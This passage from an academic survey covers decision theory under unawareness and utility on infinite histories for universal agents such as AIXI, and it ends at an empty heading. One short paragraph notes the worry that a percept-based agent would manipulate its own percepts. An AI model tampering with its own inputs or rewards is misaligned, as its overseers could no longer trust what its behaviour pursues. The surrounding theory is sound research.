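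### A placeholder for the unknown

One approach adds a catch-all outcome x to the agent's list, meaning "none of the outcomes I can describe". The catch-all may turn out to cover one new outcome, many, or none.

In their example, a patient chooses between two medicines for the same condition. Doctors have used the old drug for some time, while the new one did better in trials but has no long record. The known results are success (S) and failure (F), and either drug could also lead to a result that cannot yet be described. A state again specifies what each act would lead to, so three possible results for each drug give nine states. The bottom row gives the probabilities used in a worked example below.

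| Drug | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | S | F | S | F | x | x | S | F | x |
| New | S | S | F | F | S | F | x | x | x |
| Probability | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |

The patient can fully describe states 1 to 4. In states 5 to 9, at least one drug does something new.

The same device works in the more ordinary case where someone hurriedly lists the possible outcomes of a decision and suspects that she has left out something she already knows about. Here x stands for whatever she forgot.

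### Betting on x

The usual way to measure the utility of x is to offer it as a prize, which is difficult when nobody can describe it. Karni and Vierø allow any bet that someone could settle once the results are in. "If either drug does something unheard of, you get whatever that is" is such a bet, because in states 5 to 9 there will be a new outcome to deliver. In states 1 to 4 nothing new has turned up, so a promise to deliver x could not be kept. Acts may therefore assign x only to states 5 to 9, so no act yields x for certain.

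Karni and Vierø do not simply add x, the outcome that cannot yet be described, to the outcomes in a standard theory. The agent would then have to rank an act that yields x in every state, as if x were sure to exist. A fixed set of states also could not represent the probability of a discovery.

To calibrate x, one holds fixed what the patient gets in states 1 to 4 and varies what she gets in the others. Let success have utility 1 and failure 0. If she is indifferent between getting x in states 5 to 9 and getting a lottery there with a 0.4 chance of success and a 0.6 chance of failure, then u(x) is 0.4. If she thinks x worse than failure, one can mix it with success until the mixture is as good as failure. Suppose this happens when success has a chance of 1/3 and x a chance of 2/3. Then

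1/3 · 1 + 2/3 · u(x) = 0,

so u(x) is −0.5. A mixture of x and failure works in the same way if x is better than success.

The method yields a single number only if her answers do not depend on what she gets in states 1 to 4. The independence axiom guarantees this in a standard theory, but not here, because x cannot occur in those four states. Karni and Vierø therefore add a separability axiom, which requires her to rank prizes for states 5 to 9, including x, the same way whatever she would get in states 1 to 4. Without this axiom, x might be worth 0.4 in an act that yields success in states 1 to 4 and −0.5 in an act that yields failure there.

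Given separability and versions of the usual axioms, the patient values each act f by

U(f) = Σ P(s) · u(f(s)),

where the sum runs over all nine states and u(x) is one extra real number. Her probabilities are unique, and her utilities, including u(x), are unique up to a positive affine transformation. The usual axioms include completeness and the Archimedean axiom, so the theory excludes a patient who would refuse any chance of an unknown effect, however small, whatever she stood to gain.

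Karni and Vierø describe a model by the economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin in which one unforeseen outcome is better than every known outcome and another is worse than all of them. The agent ranks every act that could lead to an unfavourable surprise below every act that could not. With u(x), by contrast, a surprise can be merely disappointing, and an agent may accept some chance of it in return for a better chance of success.

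### Choosing between the medicines

Suppose the patient gives the states the probabilities in the table. She is sure that the old drug has no surprises left, so states 5, 6 and 9 have probability zero. She thinks that the new drug has a 0.1 chance of doing something unheard of. The old drug succeeds in states 1, 3 and 7, so its expected utility is

0.5 + 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.65.

The new drug succeeds in states 1 and 2 and yields x in states 7 and 8, so its expected utility is

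0.5 + 0.2 + (0.05 + 0.05) · u(x) = 0.7 + 0.1 · u(x).

She prefers the new drug if u(x) is above −0.5. If u(x) is −1, the new drug is worth only 0.6, and she takes the old one.

Karni and Vierø's original theory has only states 1 to 4. If the probabilities of these states keep the same ratios and add up to 1, the old drug is worth about 0.67 and the new one about 0.78, so she should take the new drug however much she fears the unknown.

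Her choices can also be evidence that she suspects her list is incomplete. When u(x) is −1, she would rather bet on the new drug's success than on the old drug's, yet she takes the old drug. If she thought success and failure were the only possible results, taking a drug would be equivalent to betting on its success, so she would take the drug she preferred to bet on. Karni and Vierø treat this pattern as a sign that an agent is aware of her unawareness. The pattern is good evidence only if success and failure cover everything else she cares about, since an unpleasant taste could also lead her to bet on one drug and take the other.

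### After a discovery

Suppose doctors find that the new drug also cures migraines. The patient can now describe this outcome, so some of her states split. State 7, for example, divides into one state in which the new drug cures migraines and another in which it does something still unknown. Reverse Bayesianism applies separately to states 1 to 4 and to states 5 to 9, which have split. The probabilities of states 1 to 4 keep their ratios to one another. When the probabilities of the parts of each state from 5 to 9 are added together, the totals keep the ratios those states had before they split.

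The theory does not determine how much probability an agent should reserve for further surprises after a discovery. Karni and Vierø note that each newly explored region of the Earth left less to explore, whereas the discovery of the structure of DNA suggested that biologists had known less than they thought. An agent whose sense of ignorance has grown will be more willing than before to bet on another surprise.

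The reserve partly answers an old objection from the economist George Shackle, which Svetlova and van Elst recount in *How Is Non-Knowledge Represented in Economic Theory?* (2012). Shackle argued that probability theory cannot handle an incomplete list of possibilities, because adding a sixth hypothesis to a list of five lowers the probabilities of the original five. In Karni and Vierø's theory, a new outcome can take its probability from the 0.1 that the patient had set aside, so the probabilities of states 1 to 4 can stay the same. She still needs some reason to set aside 0.1 rather than 0.01.

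Vierø (2021), in *An intertemporal model of growing awareness*, says that including the utility of x in this account of discovery is less straightforward than she and Karni had supposed. Her agent plans over many periods, and the possible discoveries multiply quickly. With two acts and one known outcome, there are 4 possible histories after one period, 38 after two and 618 after three. An ordinary tree with four branches at each point would have 4, 16 and 64.

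An axiom called "Unknowns are Unknowns" simplifies the problem by requiring the agent to give every undiscovered outcome the same utility when she makes a plan, whether she might discover it next year or in ten years. She knows that she may revise that utility when she finds out what the outcome is, but she does not expect to revise it upwards or downwards on average.

Another axiom keeps the utility of the unknown fixed as the agent's awareness grows. Vierø calls this perhaps the most controversial of her axioms, because it prevents the agent from learning about future surprises from past ones. She defends it by saying that the agent knows nothing about how the utilities of unknown outcomes are distributed, and that discovering one bad outcome does not mean there are no more to discover. This is a good reply to someone who thinks the worst must be over, but an agent who knows nothing about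 a distribution has the most to learn from a sample of it. If three drugs from one manufacturer had all turned out to have nasty effects, a patient who valued the unknown effects of a fourth exactly as before would be ignoring some of her best evidence.

### Unknowns of different kinds

People also expect different surprises from different acts. Vierø (2022), in *Lost in objective translation*, suggests that someone might expect good surprises from using artificial intelligence in radiology and bad ones from using it in warfare. A single u(x) cannot represent this attitude, so a model that uses one can make a sensible person look irrational.

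Her main example involves two Covid-19 vaccines with identical scientific descriptions. A woman suspects that the first might have a good effect nobody has heard of, and the second a bad one. She prefers the first vaccine to no vaccine, and no vaccine to the second. An observer who records both as "vaccine" concludes that she prefers a vaccine to no vaccine and no vaccine to a vaccine.

Vierø solves this by letting the utility of the unknown depend on both the act and the state. To test whether an agent distinguishes between unknowns, an observer can look for two acts that yield the same known outcome in every state except one, where both yield something unknown. If she strictly prefers one of the acts, she must expect a different kind of surprise from it. The test does not show how many kinds she has in mind, because an unknown of middling value has the same effect on her choices as a lottery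 between a good unknown and a bad one. People also cannot bet on a particular kind, because an observer can verify that a vaccine did something new, but not that the effect was the "something terrible" the woman had in mind.

This is more realistic, but it makes each number less informative. The threshold of −0.5 in the medicine example now applies only to the surprises the patient expects from that drug, and we may learn nothing about it from her choices about other drugs. If every act can have its own utility for the unknown, the theory can also fit almost any ranking of two acts that both risk a surprise.

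### Keeping options open

A different approach is to look at what an agent will give up to postpone a choice, without assigning a utility to the unknown. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, considers an agent who first chooses a menu of options and later chooses one option from it. She has a preference for flexibility if she always finds a menu at least as good as any smaller menu it contains. She may strictly prefer two menus combined into one over either menu alone.

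Suppose a traveller can buy a ticket to Cardiff, a ticket to Bangkok, or an open ticket that is valid for either. She thinks it equally likely that she will have one of two tastes when the time comes. With the first taste, Cardiff is worth 4 and Bangkok 1. With the second, Cardiff is worth 2 and Bangkok 5. Each single ticket has an expected value of 3. With the open ticket she can go to Cardiff if she has the first taste and to Bangkok if she has the second, which gives an expected value of 4.5. In general, a menu A is worth

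V(A) = Σ P(t) · max u(a, t),

where t ranges over her possible future tastes and the maximum is over the options a on the menu.

Kreps later reinterpreted this as a model of unforeseen contingencies. The traveller need not be able to say what might change her mind, because the theorist infers the possible tastes from her ranking of menus. In Kreps's original theory, many sets of tastes fit the same ranking. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) gives the agent a richer set of menus to rank and shows that the set of future tastes is then essentially unique. It also lets her prefer a smaller menu in some contingencies, as she might if she wanted to commit herself in advance.

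Even so, we may not be able to tell from a ranking of menus how likely the traveller thinks each taste is. Every menu keeps its value if we lower the probability of the first taste from 1/2 to 1/3 and multiply its utilities by 1.5, while raising the probability of the second from 1/2 to 2/3 and multiplying its utilities by 0.75. *Conditional Preference for Flexibility* (Sadowski, 2009) makes this criticism of the existing representations and responds by letting the agent's ranking of menus depend on information.

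Menus have a more basic limit in what they can show about the unknown. The traveller would also pay extra for the open ticket if she had foreseen exactly why her tastes might change, so her choice does not show that she expects anything unforeseen. The ticket also covers only places she can already name. Her preference therefore shows how much she values being able to respond to a surprise with familiar options. That ability matters to a patient who can stop taking a drug when something odd happens, but its value does not show how bad the odd effect would be. Vierø points out that the agent in her own model must make a final choice at once, and so needs some estimate of what the surprise will be worth.

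### Valuing what others understand better

Some outcomes are neither fully described nor completely unknown. A buyer may have heard of quantum computers and know that they factor integers quickly, but have no idea what a qubit is. Halpern and Piermont (2018), in *Partial Awareness*, describe her as aware of a concept without being aware of the properties that define it. They consider three conditions under which she must value two machines equally:

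- The machines share all their properties, including those she cannot name.
- The machines share every property and every concept that she is aware of.
- The machines share every property that she is aware of, whatever concepts they fall under.

The last condition is the most demanding because it requires her to value quantum and conventional computers equally if they differ only in properties she cannot name. The middle condition allows her to pay more for a quantum computer because she can tell that it is one. She can also write a contract requiring a quantum computer, even though she could not list the properties she wants.

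Under the weakest condition, she may value two things differently without being able to express any difference between them. Halpern and Piermont defend this with the example of someone who buys a share because others are buying it, and assumes it has some merit she has not identified. They think such reasoning contributes to the high prices of some cryptocurrencies. The conditions do not determine how much more the share is worth to her, but the example suggests she could get a value from people who understand the share better.

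### Transformative experience

The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that other people's reports are of limited help in valuing some experiences we have not had. Someone deciding whether to have a child may care a great deal about what parenthood will feel like, but on Paul's view she can find this out only by having a child. Paul calls such experiences transformative and thinks the principles of rational choice do not apply to decisions that may lead to them.

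Steele and Stefánsson (2022), in *Transformative experience, awareness growth and the limits of rational planning*, accept that the change is radical but deny that it rules out rational choice, interpreting it as awareness growth. The prospective parent does not know what the possible experiences are, let alone which one she will have. She may discover a kind of tiredness that still allows her to function, which expands her set of possibilities. Or she may realise that her child's sociability affects how much she enjoys other people's company, which refines the set.

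One could infer the value she gives to the unknown from her preferences. If she would choose parenthood given any event she can describe, but overall prefers to remain childless, she must expect parenthood to be worse than childlessness in the events she cannot describe. That is no help to someone who has not made up her mind. To guide such a person, Steele and Stefánsson propose a principle called Awareness Reflection. It considers the supposition that her awareness will grow, with no other change that would make her a worse judge, and that she will then have some value function V⁺. Given that supposition, her present value for any outcome o should match her future one:

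V(o | V⁺) = V⁺(o).

She rarely knows what her future values will be, but she may have probabilities for them. If she is sure that her awareness will grow in this way, does not expect her probabilities for events to change, and does not mind which values she ends up with, the principle implies that

V(o) = Σ P(Vᵢ⁺) · Vᵢ⁺(o),

where the sum runs over the value functions she might come to have.

The patient could use this formula to find u(x). Suppose she thinks there is a 0.7 chance that, once she understood the new drug's unknown effect, she would value it at −0.2, and a 0.3 chance that she would value it at −2. Then

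u(x) = 0.7 · (−0.2) + 0.3 · (−2) = −0.74.

This is below −0.5, so she should take the old drug.

The calculation changes if she expects to revise her probabilities too. Suppose two futures are equally likely. In one, she will give some event a probability of 0.2 and value its outcome at −5. In the other, the probability will be 0.1 and the value 1. Steele and Stefánsson's more general principle averages the products of probability and value, which gives

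0.5 · 0.2 · (−5) + 0.5 · 0.1 · 1 = −0.45.

If she now gives the event a probability of 0.15, its outcome is worth −3 to her now. This is lower than −2, the simple average of the two values, because the outcome gets more weight in the future in which she will think it more likely.

Becoming a parent may also change what someone cares about, and it is not obvious that she should adopt her future self's values. Steele and Stefánsson reply that she need defer only to future selves she considers more enlightened, and that she must assign a nonzero probability to becoming more aware without changing in any other way. But if every parent she knows has changed in both awareness and values, she has no examples of people who only became more aware from which to predict her own values.

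### When to keep refining

The agent could also try to learn more before choosing. London and Mohseni showed that she should stop refining her options once the expected gain from the next refinement is less than its cost. Their proof assumes that every refinement has the same cost, and that the expected gain shrinks each time and approaches zero. If each refinement costs 0.5 and the successive expected gains are 1.5, 0.75 and 0.375, she should refine twice and then act, for an expected net gain of 1.25.

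The assumption of diminishing gains matters because some discoveries, like the structure of DNA, reveal how much more there is to find. Suppose the first refinement had an expected gain of 0.3 and the second a gain of 2. An agent who stopped as soon as the next gain was below 0.5 would never start, although the two refinements together would gain her 2.3 at a cost of 1.

Refinement can also help an agent who does not know how to weigh her values against each other. Suppose a doctor is torn between honesty, which favours telling a patient bad news, and compassion, which favours keeping quiet. She might think of a way to break the news that is both more honest and kinder than any option she had considered. She could then choose it without deciding how much weight to give honesty relative to compassion. London and Mohseni show that this has a positive probability if her expectations allow for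 such an option.

They prove a similar result for bargaining. Two people who divide a good can both expect to gain from distinguishing its parts if they might value the parts differently. In the extreme case, the arborist wants only the seeds of the orange and the baker wants only the rind, so each gets twice as much of what they want as they would by halving the orange.

The agent must still put a value on the unknown. To compare the expected gain with what she would give up, she needs a probability distribution over the values she might discover, much as Steele and Stefánsson's prospective parent does.

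### What could justify the number

Karni and Vierø can defend u(x), like the probability of the athlete's new state, as a description of the agent's choices, but this again doesn't help a patient who is still deciding. The meaning of u(x) is also unclear. Karni and Vierø treat it as a measure of emotions such as fear and excitement, while in her intertemporal model Vierø also interprets it as the average quality the agent expects undiscovered outcomes to have. The two can differ, since someone may dread surprises that she expects to be mostly harmless.

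If u(x) measures an emotion, the patient can find it by introspection, but it gives her little information about the drug. Steele and Stefánsson call a generic attitude to the unknown "a far last resort" as a basis for valuing the catch-all. They would instead have her look at how surprises turned out in similar decisions. Grant and Quiggin suggest a similar inference but conclude that the unexpected is always bad. Steele and Stefánsson think one can be more discriminating and that someone changing career, for instance, might infer that surprises in such decisions are sometimes moderately good and sometimes moderately bad.

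Averaging the values of past surprises is the best available answer, and it can justify a rough estimate. It is least reliable when a few surprises are very bad. Suppose the patient looks at 100 past surprises from new drugs. If 99 of them were worth 0.1 and one was a disaster worth −60, the average is −0.501, and she should take the old drug. If her records began after the disaster, the average would be 0.1, and she should take the new one.

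Her choice also depends on how likely she thinks a surprise is. If she doubles the probability of states 7 and 8 and scales down the first four states to compensate, the old drug is worth about 0.633 and the new one about 0.622 + 0.2 · u(x). The threshold for u(x) rises from −0.5 to about 0.06, so she should now refuse the new drug even if she thinks its unknown effects are no worse than failure.

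A rough estimate of u(x) is sometimes enough. With the original probabilities, a patient who is confident that no surprise would be worse than failure should take the new drug, whatever the exact value of u(x). But if the evidence only allows her to place u(x) between −1 and 0.2, the new drug is worth between 0.6 and 0.72. The old drug's 0.65 falls inside that range, so she cannot tell from the evidence which drug is better.

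## Valuing a history that is still unfolding

The patient will find out what her drug did, but if an outcome is an endless series of events, the agent never sees all of it. The woman who moved to another city is in a similar position, since she has seen one year of a life whose whole course matters to her. Theorists of universal agents study an idealised version of her problem, in which the agent takes an action and receives a percept at each step. Each outcome is a history, the whole infinite sequence of actions and percepts. The agent only ever sees a prefix, which is the finite part of the history that has happened so far.

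A policy is a rule that chooses an action after every prefix. A policy and the agent's beliefs about its environment together determine how probable each prefix is. The agent can then rank policies by the expected utility of the history each one produces.

### AIXI

Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. AIXI considers every environment that a program could simulate. It gives an environment ν the initial weight 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program for ν, so ten extra bits reduce the weight by a factor of 1,024. It updates these weights on its percepts, each of which includes a numerical reward, and follows the policy with the highest expected total reward. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no agent has a higher expected reward averaged over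 all environments with these weights, though other agents may do better in a particular environment. AIXI is a theoretical ideal because no program can compute its choices exactly.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, replace the total reward with a utility function on whole histories. (Some of AIXI's hypotheses predict only a finite prefix, which makes expected utility ambiguous, but the difficulties below arise even if every hypothesis predicts for ever.)

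### When late events matter less and less

A utility function on histories is continuous if events that occur late enough can change the utility only by an arbitrarily small amount. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023) defines this formally as the condition that, for every ε > 0, there is a finite number of steps H such that any two histories that agree for the first H steps have utilities within ε of each other.

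Suppose each reward lies between 0 and 1, and the reward at step t has weight 2^(−t). After H steps, the remaining weights add up to 2^(−H), so after ten steps the rest of the history can add at most 1/1,024. A more patient agent can also have a continuous utility function. If each weight is 99.9% of the one before, the future accounts for more than 1% of the total weight until step 4,603. But an agent who cares only about her long-run average reward has a discontinuous utility function, because no prefix affects that average.

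Every computable utility function is continuous. Suppose a program reads a history and calculates its utility to within ε. The program must stop after reading only a finite prefix. It would give the same answer for every history that begins with this prefix, so their utilities all lie within 2ε of one another.

de Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, puts the definition in terms of bounds. One program calculates a lower bound on the utility from each prefix, another calculates an upper bound, and the two bounds converge as the prefix grows. For the rewards with weights 2^(−t), the lower bound is the weighted total so far and the upper bound is that total plus 2^(−H).

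A continuous utility function is not always computable. For example, if all programs are numbered, a utility function could add up discounted rewards but count the reward at step t only if program t eventually halts. This function is continuous because later rewards matter less and less, but no general method can determine which rewards count.

### A button that may never be pressed

One of the three tenets Demski attributed to reductive utility was computability. His counterexample in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* is an agent who can press a button on any day. A history is worth 10 if she ever presses it and −10 if she never does.

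The prefix determines the utility only once she has pressed the button. Even after a million days without a press, she might press it tomorrow or never, so the lower bound stays at −10 and the upper bound at 10. A program that searches the history for a press will run forever if there is none. The utility function is therefore neither continuous nor computable, although it is easy to state and does not seem absurd. A defender of computability could welcome this result, because requiring computability rules out an agent who is always content to wait one more day and ends up with the worst outcome.

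Demski replies that the agent needs only a probability that she will ever press the button, which she can update each day. For example, suppose she initially gives probability 1/2 to never pressing it, 1/4 to pressing it on the first day, 1/8 to the second, and so on. Her expected utility is

1/2 · 10 + 1/2 · (−10) = 0.

If she has not pressed the button after n days, the probability that she ever will is 1/(1 + 2ⁿ). After three days this is 1/9, and her expected utility is about −7.8. She can easily compute these numbers and see that pressing the button now would guarantee her a utility of 10, so she presses it.

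Demski does not claim that this solves every problem of procrastination. If waiting has a real benefit, an agent could keep waiting forever while coherently believing each day that it will eventually stop. Logical induction, his preferred account of belief, does not guarantee that an agent will form correct beliefs about such questions.

Kosoy, in her review of the essay, changes the beliefs in the example. Suppose someone chooses a program at random by tossing a fair coin for each bit, and the button is pressed on day n if and only if the program halts after n steps. One can compute the probability of any n-day prefix by running every possibility for n steps, since a program can read only finitely many bits in that time. But the probability that the button is ever pressed is the probability that a random program halts, which is known as Chaitin's constant and is uncomputable.

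If Ω is the probability that the program halts, the expected utility is 20Ω − 10. We can approach Ω from below by running more programs for longer and adding up the probabilities of those that halt, but we can't tell how far the total still is from Ω. An agent offered a guaranteed utility of 5 instead should refuse it if Ω is above 3/4. If she waits for the running total to pass 3/4 before deciding, she will eventually learn that she should refuse when Ω is above 3/4, but will otherwise wait forever.

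This difficulty disappears if the utility function and the probabilities of prefixes are computable. The agent can then approximate expected utility to any desired precision by averaging over prefixes of some finite length, provided there are finitely many actions and percepts. Demski has shown that expectations can be computable even when utility is not, depending on what the agent believes. Kosoy doubts that agents need uncomputable utility functions and would first like to understand the computable case thoroughly.

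### Why there may be no best policy

Discontinuity can also leave an agent without a best policy, even if every calculation is easy. In an example from Wyeth and Hutter, an agent can claim a reward once. It receives 1 − 1/t if it claims the reward at step t, and nothing if it never claims it. Claiming at step 2 yields 0.5, and claiming at step 100 yields 0.99. No policy is best because claiming one step later always yields more, and an agent that keeps waiting for the larger reward receives nothing.

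One response is to settle for a policy that is nearly as good as any other. No policy yields 1 or more, so a plan to claim the reward at step 100 falls short of any alternative by at most 0.01. The agent must then stick to the plan, even though at step 100 it would still gain by waiting one more step.

Continuity removes the problem if the agent has only finitely many actions and percepts. Take a sequence of policies whose expected utilities approach the least upper bound over all policies. There are finitely many first actions, so infinitely many of these policies share one. Of those, infinitely many also agree on what to do after every prefix of length one, since there are finitely many such prefixes. Repeating this step for longer prefixes gives a limit policy, and for any number of steps, the sequence contains policies that agree with it for that long. Mathematicians call this property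 of the set of policies compactness.

By continuity, two policies that agree for long enough have nearly the same expected utility. The limit policy therefore reaches the expected utility that the others approach, so it is a best policy. In the example, the policies "claim at step 10", "claim at step 100" and so on have the limit "never claim". Their utilities approach 1, but the limit has utility 0 because the utility function is discontinuous there. If we multiply the reward at step t by 0.9ᵗ, the utility function becomes continuous and the agent does best to claim at step 4, for a reward of about 0.49.

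Without compactness, an agent with a continuous utility function may have no best policy. Suppose the agent names a positive whole number n at the first step and receives 1 − 1/n. The utility is settled after one step, so it is continuous, but there is no best number. A best policy can also exist without continuity. The agent with the button has a discontinuous utility function and many best policies, since pressing the button on any day is worth 10.

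Continuity also helps an agent that has to learn how its environment works. Yang and colleagues prove that if the agent's utility function is continuous, some algorithm can find a nearly optimal policy with high probability from a limited number of trials. The limit depends on the desired accuracy and the number of states and actions, but not on the unknown probabilities. The algorithm ignores everything after a suitable horizon and treats the task as finite. If the utility function is also computable, the amount of calculation is also limited.

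The same researchers had earlier shown that no such guarantee exists for some goals about the infinite future. An agent that wants to reach a place eventually may have to choose between a door that never opens and one that opens with probability one in a million on each attempt. The second door is certain to open eventually if the agent keeps trying, but a thousand trials will probably not distinguish it from the first. The same problem arises with any larger number of trials if the second door's chance of opening is small enough.

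### Utilities without an upper limit

A continuous utility function is bounded if there are finitely many actions and percepts. For some finite n, the first n steps of any history determine its utility to within 1, and there are only finitely many possible sequences of n steps. An unbounded utility function therefore requires either infinitely many possible percepts, which de Blanc allows, or a discontinuity. An example of a discontinuous, unbounded utility function is the number of steps before the agent first sees a red light, or 0 if it never sees one.

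Unbounded utilities can make expected utility infinite. If environment n has probability 2^(−n) and yields utility 2ⁿ, each of the infinitely many environments adds 1 to the expected utility. With the same probabilities, if environment n yields only n, the expected utility is 2.

de Blanc proves that slower growth does not help an agent like AIXI. He assumes that the agent gives every computable environment some positive probability, with a computable lower limit on how small it can be. He also assumes that the utility is computably unbounded, which means that a program can find prefixes that guarantee utilities as high as one likes. The expected utility of every policy is then infinite or undefined. If the utility is computably unbounded in both directions, it is undefined.

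The proof uses the fact that short programs can produce enormous numbers. Let B(n) be the largest number that any of the first n programs produces, ignoring those that never halt. For any computable function f, B(n) exceeds f(n) for infinitely many n. Each of these large numbers corresponds to an environment that runs the program producing it, finds a sequence of percepts worth at least that number, and shows the agent that sequence whatever the agent does. The probabilities of these environments have a computable lower bound, but their utilities outgrow every computable function, so infinitely many of them each add at least 1 to the expected utility. Experience can't rule them all out, because one can build them to match any history so far.

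An earlier paper, *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007), gives a similar result for a simpler model, in which a computable utility function has finite expectations if and only if it is bounded. To keep expectations finite, de Blanc writes, one could exclude some computable environments or use an uncomputable utility function, since some uncomputable functions are unbounded and still have finite expectations. He thinks a bounded utility function may be the simplest choice.

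Bounding the value of histories can make an agent who is already well off refuse small risks. If no history can be worth more than 100 or less than 0, and she expects a life worth 99, she will refuse any improvement that carries a 2% risk of a life worth 0, because even if the improvement would otherwise take her to 100, the gamble is worth only 98.

### Caring about what one never perceives

de Blanc's remaining suggestion is to let utility depend on something other than percepts. He describes the usual assumption as philosophically questionable, because it resembles supposing that people care about their perceptions of family and friends rather than about family and friends.

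Wyeth and Hutter cite a 2012 proposal by Alex Mennen as one of the earlier attempts to give AIXI a different utility function. Like de Blanc, Mennen was worried that such an agent would manipulate its own percepts. He therefore defined utility on the program that runs the world together with the agent's actions, since these determine everything that happens. If ℓ(q) is the length of program q, a policy has the value

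Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) · U(q, the actions that the policy takes in q),

where the sum runs over all programs. Percepts are now only evidence about which program is running. Mennen assumed that U is bounded. He also noticed that a reward of 1 − 1/n for waiting until step n leaves the agent with no best policy, and proved that a continuity condition on sequences of actions restores one.

The woman in the new city could use such a function to express a preference for real friends over convincing imitations, even if she could never tell them apart, because two programs that produce the same percepts whatever she does can have different utilities. But no experience will change their relative probabilities, so her choices between them depend on the weights she started with. Someone also has to write a function that can recognise friendship in an arbitrary program, which is as hard as detecting beauty in an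 arrangement of quarks.

### When a history is worth the sum of its rewards

AIXI's original goal, the total reward, is much simpler than an arbitrary function on histories. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, conjectured in 2004 that we can think of any goal as maximising the expected sum of a numerical signal, the reward. This is known as the reward hypothesis.

In one sense this is trivially true of any agent with a utility for every prefix. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) points out that the reward for each step can be defined as the resulting change in utility. If a prefix has utility 3 and the next event extends it to one with utility 5, the reward is 2. But this reward may depend on everything that has happened before, so calculating it may require remembering the entire history. The hypothesis is more interesting if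 the reward must be Markov, meaning that it depends only on the latest step.

*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) adds one of three successively stronger axioms to von Neumann and Morgenstern's. Suppose a traveller can reach a town by train or bus, and then go to a concert or a museum.

Memorylessness requires that her ranking of what comes next not depend on how she reached her present state. If she prefers the concert after taking the train, she must also prefer it after taking the bus. Her utilities for the continuations with and without the journey then represent the same ranking of lotteries, so they can differ only by a positive affine transformation. The utility of a step t followed by a continuation h is therefore

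u(t, then h) = r(t) + m(t) · u(h),

where r(t) is a reward and m(t) a positive multiplier. For instance, let the concert be worth 10 and the museum 6. A pleasant train journey might have a reward of 1 and a multiplier of 1, which gives totals of 11 and 7. A tiring bus journey might have a reward of 0 and a multiplier of 0.5, which gives 5 and 3.

Additivity requires every multiplier to be 1, so utility is the sum of the rewards. The bus may then make the day worse, but it can't change the gap of 4 between the concert and the museum. Path-obliviousness requires that only the first and last states matter, so the utility of a journey is the value of its last state minus the value of its first. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh suggest that this fits chess and freestyle swimming, but not gymnastics or diving, where the point is how one performs.

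Bowling and colleagues do not assume that the agent can see the complete state of its environment. Their axiom, temporal γ-indifference, concerns the effect of putting the same step t in front of two prospects A and B. It must multiply the strength of the agent's preference between them by some factor γ(t) from 0 to 1. If the factor is 1, the agent is indifferent between these two gambles on a fair coin:

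- Heads yields t followed by A, and tails yields B alone.
- Heads yields t followed by B, and tails yields A alone.

Each gamble gives the agent an even chance of A, B and the extra step, and the agent does not mind which prospect the step delays. Given von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, this condition holds if and only if utility has the form above with γ(t) as the multiplier. The condition is equivalent to a version of memorylessness if the multiplier may exceed 1, and to additivity if it must equal 1.

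The agent with the button satisfies this axiom, despite its discontinuous utility function. Let pressing the button have a reward of 20 and a factor of 0, so that nothing after it counts. Let waiting have a reward of 0 and a factor of 1. A history is then worth 20 if it contains a press and 0 otherwise. Subtracting 10 gives the original utilities.

### Comparing policies that never end

The preferences in these theories range over finite histories, so comparing policies that run forever requires a further rule. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh take the limit of the utilities of ever longer prefixes, and assume that it exists. Bowling and colleagues say that an agent weakly prefers one policy to another if, from some step onwards, it always weakly prefers the first policy's prefixes to the second's. Under this rule, pressing the button on the tenth day is better than never pressing it, because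 it is better at every step from the tenth onwards.

However, the rule can leave some policies unranked. Suppose one policy earns 1, −1, 1, −1 and so on, while another earns 0.5 at the first step and nothing afterwards. The first policy's running total alternates between 1 and 0, while the second's remains 0.5, so neither policy stays ahead. The agent has complete preferences over finite histories, but it neither prefers one of these policies nor is indifferent between them.

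Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, treat this rule as one choice among several. They compare rewards to expressions in a language. A reward of 7 has no meaning apart from the preferences it represents. Whether rewards can express a goal depends on how one combines them and connects the result to preferences over policies.

### Goals that rewards cannot express

Some simple goals violate temporal γ-indifference. Suppose a traveller wants to spend one of two evenings at the theatre and the other at a restaurant, in either order. After the theatre she prefers the restaurant, and after the restaurant she prefers the theatre. A factor from 0 to 1 can weaken a preference but cannot reverse it like this. Bowling and colleagues analyse a case with the same structure, which David Abel and others had used to show the limits of Markov rewards. The remedy is to include more of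 the past in what the agent observes. If the traveller's latest percept records where she went yesterday, the reward can depend on it.

More memory doesn't help when the preferences violate von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. Suppose a taxi firm wants to earn as much as possible, provided that its expected safety score is not negative. A fast trip earns 1 and has a safety score of −1, while a careful trip earns 0 and has a safety score of 1. The firm prefers an even chance of either trip to a certain fast trip, because the even chance has an expected safety score of 0 and the certain fast trip breaks the firm's rule. If each option is then mixed equally with a careful trip, the first becomes a 1/4 chance of a fast trip and the second a 1/2 chance. Both now satisfy the rule and the second earns more, so the firm prefers the second. This reversal violates independence, and Bowling and colleagues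 show that such constraints can violate the Archimedean axiom too.

A designer with a goal may also see things that the agent cannot. Bowling and colleagues extend their theorem to the case where the designer has preferences over her own observations and sends the agent a reward. She must be able to observe what she cares about, but the agent doesn't need to.

One can also value a history step by step while letting rewards depend on the past. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) lets attitudes to time and risk depend on everything that has happened. One of its axioms requires continuity over whole life paths, whereas the usual axiom requires it only over plans for the future, with the past held fixed.

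### Best policies without a reward function

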